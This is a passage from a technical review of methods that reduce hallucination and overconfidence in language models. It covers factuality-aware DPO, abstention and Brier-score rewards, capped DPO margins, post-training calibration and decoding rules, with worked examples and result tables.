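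$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

Here m measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. After the swap, Δh is 1 if only the preferred response is factual. Otherwise Δh is 0, and the pair keeps the ordinary DPO loss.

The researchers set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, training initially pushes the two responses in a pair with Δh = 1 apart about twice as strongly as ordinary DPO does. That push falls by half only when m reaches 100 nats, where ordinary DPO's push would be almost zero. The table shows the share of responses to held-out questions that GPT-4o-mini counted as hallucinations.

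| Model | Before | Swapping only | Extra margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | – | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | – | – | 11.6% |

The full method nearly halved the average hallucination rate, from 22.0% to 11.6%. The paper claims an improvement in all seven models, but Gemma 2 2B hallucinated more afterward than before, though less than after ordinary DPO.

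The extra margin helped most models even without swapping. For a pair in the wrong order, Δh is −1, so the formula adds 100 to m. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair starts close to zero, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding bad comparisons.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA avoids this problem. Qwen2.5 14B picked the correct answer 58.5% of the time after factuality-aware DPO, up from 50.0%. The model had to choose an option, so it could not have gained by abstaining. On the open questions, we can't tell how many false answers became correct and how many became vaguer. Chaduvula and colleagues did not test any proprietary models.

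*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a way to build preference comparisons automatically. The method samples several responses to each prompt from the model, ranks them by estimated truthfulness and applies DPO. One version estimates truthfulness by checking claims against reference text, and another uses only the model's own confidence. If the model gives a scientist's birth year as 1912 in seven of ten samples, the confidence-based version favours 1912. This helps if the model's most frequent answers are usually right, but it reinforces any mistake the model makes consistently.

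In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues adapted both SFT and DPO to favour accurate responses. They report more factual responses with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The drawback is a longer pipeline, with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions.

A single label for a whole response is also crude. If a preferred biography has ten sentences and two are false, DPO tends to make the false ones more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a version of DPO that checks each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences in preferred responses and the incorrect ones in rejected responses. This requires a reliable way to check every sentence.

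None of these methods gives the model facts beyond those in the training responses, so their effect may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that several preference methods for factuality worked poorly on questions unlike those in training. The researchers concluded from the token probabilities that training had changed the models too little rather than too much.

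### Scoring abstention above error

*TruthRL* changes the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, so answering earns more than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose a group has two responses, one that abstains and one that makes up an answer. If everything except a right answer earns −1, both rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-level reward, the abstention earns 0 and the average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the invented answer less likely.

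In the experiments, the two-level reward soon reduced abstention to nearly zero. During training with the three-level reward, the model came to abstain more often on one group of questions and less often on another, so it was not just learning to decline at a fixed rate. Kang and colleagues saw that failure when "I don't know" labels did not match the questions a model found unfamiliar.

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) adds abstention to SFT. The method samples several responses to each training prompt, and a second language model scores them. If the scores are consistently low, the method replaces the example answer with a refusal or an admission of uncertainty. The abstentions are therefore used for prompts that the model being fine-tuned handles badly, but only if the scoring model can recognize false answers.

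Both methods turn guesses into abstentions. The developer also has to choose the penalty for an error, which should be higher for a medical service than for a quiz.

### A reward for honest confidence

An abstention doesn't tell the user how close the model was to answering. In the method described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model answers and then states its confidence q as a number from 0 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward for each outcome:

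$$R=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which measures the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance.

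| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reward is also still higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the average reward is p², so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct averages 0.36 and one with a 40% chance averages 0.16.

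A scoring rule is called proper if a model gets its best average score by stating its true confidence. The Brier penalty is one example. Another is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, but this score has no lower limit. If we add it to 1 point for a right answer, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty prevents this because it can't exceed 1.

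The researchers report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, even on kinds of questions not in the training data. The method mainly adjusts the model's confidence rather than correcting its answers.

### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen3-8B and concluded that improving calibration reduces accuracy. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.372 after ordinary RLVR to 0.139 with the Brier reward. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, was 40.0% after ordinary RLVR and 32.8% with the Brier reward.

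The other results are more mixed. Average accuracy over the five sets fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%, and accuracy rose on three of them. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a drop of 7 points is about two problems. Accuracy also fell on three sets of programming problems, in one case from 32.0% to 26.7%. Accuracy therefore seems to fall on some tasks but not in general.

Just asking a model to state its confidence may also lower its score. The model trained with ordinary RLVR averaged 60.4% when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when it had to state its confidence.

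Ma and colleagues attribute the conflict to the direction of each training step. If a model is overconfident, the calibration term shifts probability towards less confident responses. Because confident responses are right more often, this also shifts probability away from right answers. There is no such conflict at the maximum of the average reward, where the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right, but the conflict can still slow or divert training on the way there.

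Their solution uses one reward for correctness, which adjusts only the reasoning and answer tokens, and another for confidence, which adjusts only the tokens where the model states its confidence. Accuracy averaged 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

However, their confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the share of right answers among several attempts and the result of the attempt itself (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose the two have equal weight, 60% of attempts are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.8 after a right attempt and 0.3 after a wrong one, and the model minimizes the average gap by always stating 80%. A target based only on the share of right attempts would remove this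 incentive to overstate, but in their tests that version had a higher ECE, at 0.209.

*RL-ARC* (2026) presents a later method that also builds on the Brier score and aims to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy.

### Capping the DPO margin

A ceiling on the gap that DPO opens between two responses might limit overconfidence. Standard DPO pushes the responses apart with strength β σ(−βm), where m is the current gap. With β at 0.1, this strength is 0.05 when m is 0, about 0.027 when m is 10 and 0.0007 when m is 50. It never reaches zero, even if the two responses contain birth years that the model has no basis for choosing between.

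Huang and colleagues therefore replace βm in the loss with the smaller of βm and a cap M. Once βm reaches the cap, the loss stops changing and the pair no longer affects training. The cap is

$$M=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the reference model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M is 3.8 if the reference model is certain, 3.6 if it is evenly split between two tokens and 2.5 if it is evenly split among 100. The cap therefore adjusts only slightly to moderate uncertainty. It is also loose, since m can still reach 38 nats if β is 0.1 and M is 3.8.

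They tested both versions on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B over repeated passes through the same comparisons, and again counted confident errors on their 22,267 factual questions.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, capped | ECE, ordinary | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
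| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The cap reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes but by only 2.4% after one. In three other models, the reduction after one pass was at most 11%. The researchers say that margins normally stay below the cap during a single pass, so some of these small differences may be chance.

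Stopping early is a simpler way to get most of the benefit. After one pass, ordinary DPO had the same accuracy as the capped version after eight passes, a lower ECE and only 71 additional confident errors. The capped model's ECE kept rising with further training, so the cap slowed the loss of calibration but did not prevent it.

Most of the problem existed before this training began, since the starting model already made 1,615 confident errors. The cap mainly protects a model from damage caused by long training on few comparisons. On Qwen3 8B, where ordinary DPO did not make the margins grow out of control, the cap made almost no difference.

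This approach works in the opposite direction from factuality-aware DPO, which widens the margin when only one response is factual. Chaduvula and colleagues measured how often their models were wrong but not how confident the models were in the remaining errors, so factuality-aware DPO could reduce false answers while making the remaining ones harder to detect.

### Repairing confidence after training

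Developers can also leave preference training as it is and correct the model's confidence afterwards. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3-4B, an instruct model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and gave it a further round of SFT on seven tasks. The data also included answers followed by the question "Is this answer correct?" and the label "Yes" or "No". For open questions, they then used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's confidence. They also trained copies of the same model on the same data with GRPO and with DPO.

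| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT cut ECE by about four-fifths and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The abstract says GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both, and only DPO lowered AUROC, which measures that separation. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of questions.

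The repair depended on the choice of examples. For mathematics and factual questions, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

SFT did not improve the model's recall of facts. On TriviaQA questions without supporting documents, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.255 to 0.050. But better-calibrated confidence can help a system decide when to look up documents that supply the missing facts. When the system looked up only the answers with confidence below 70%, it did so for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every answer.

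Before the repair, confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. When each model looked up about a fifth of questions, the repaired model gained 8.3 percentage points and the original gained 7.9. The repair therefore mainly gave control over how often the system looks things up, and did not much improve its choice of questions.

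Another repair uses the base model as a guide because it is often well calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, adjust only the post-trained model's temperature, using questions but no correct answers. When both models choose the same option, the base model's confidence is a useful target. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer and would be misleading to copy, so the method gives more weight to matching how the two models settle on an answer across their later layers.

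On MMLU, this lowered ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. For the two larger models, a temperature fitted using the correct answers did only slightly better.

A single temperature never changes which option ranks first, so the answers stay the same. It also adjusts equally confident answers by the same amount, whether they are right or wrong. If the top option leads its only serious alternative by 4 logits, for example, a temperature of 2 lowers its probability from 98% to 88%. The method needs access to the base model, and most of the tests used multiple-choice questions.

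### Changing the decoding rule

Contrasting layers, or DoLa, aims to improve a network's answers without retraining it. It converts the state at an earlier layer into next-token probabilities and favours tokens whose probability rises most between that layer and the last one, on the idea that later layers add factual information. Suppose an earlier layer gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 10% as the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives them 50% and 40%. The probability of "Canberra" quadruples while that of "Sydney" rises by a quarter, so the rule picks "Canberra".

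Self-consistency draws several answers and keeps the most common one. A confidence threshold makes the system abstain when the model's probabilities are too spread out. Huang and colleagues tested these rules and two kinds of prompting on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 4,422 questions. The model made 324 confident errors on these questions.

| Method | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
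| Prompt to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to correct itself | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Self-consistency with 10 samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrasting layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Threshold on the spread of probabilities | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The three decoding rules kept at least 97% of right answers, but even the best of them removed only 27 of the 324 errors. The two prompting methods lost many more right answers with no greater benefit. On Llama 3.1 8B, self-correction kept only 1.9% of right answers.

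The earlier results on layers help explain why contrasting layers helped so little. In confident errors, the wrong token also gains most of its lead in the last layers, so a decoding rule that favours late gains may favour the error too. Self-consistency fails when the model repeats the same false answer, and a threshold on spread misses errors that the model makes with almost no spread.

The test is harsh because it counts only high-confidence errors. A threshold should work much better on low-confidence ones, but the table doesn't show how many of those each method removed.

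The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models removed a much larger share of wrong answers of all kinds, but it also cut the number of right answers to between 73% and 92% of the original. None of the four models would have met the 97% requirement, so the check is useful mainly where a missing answer does much less harm than a false one.
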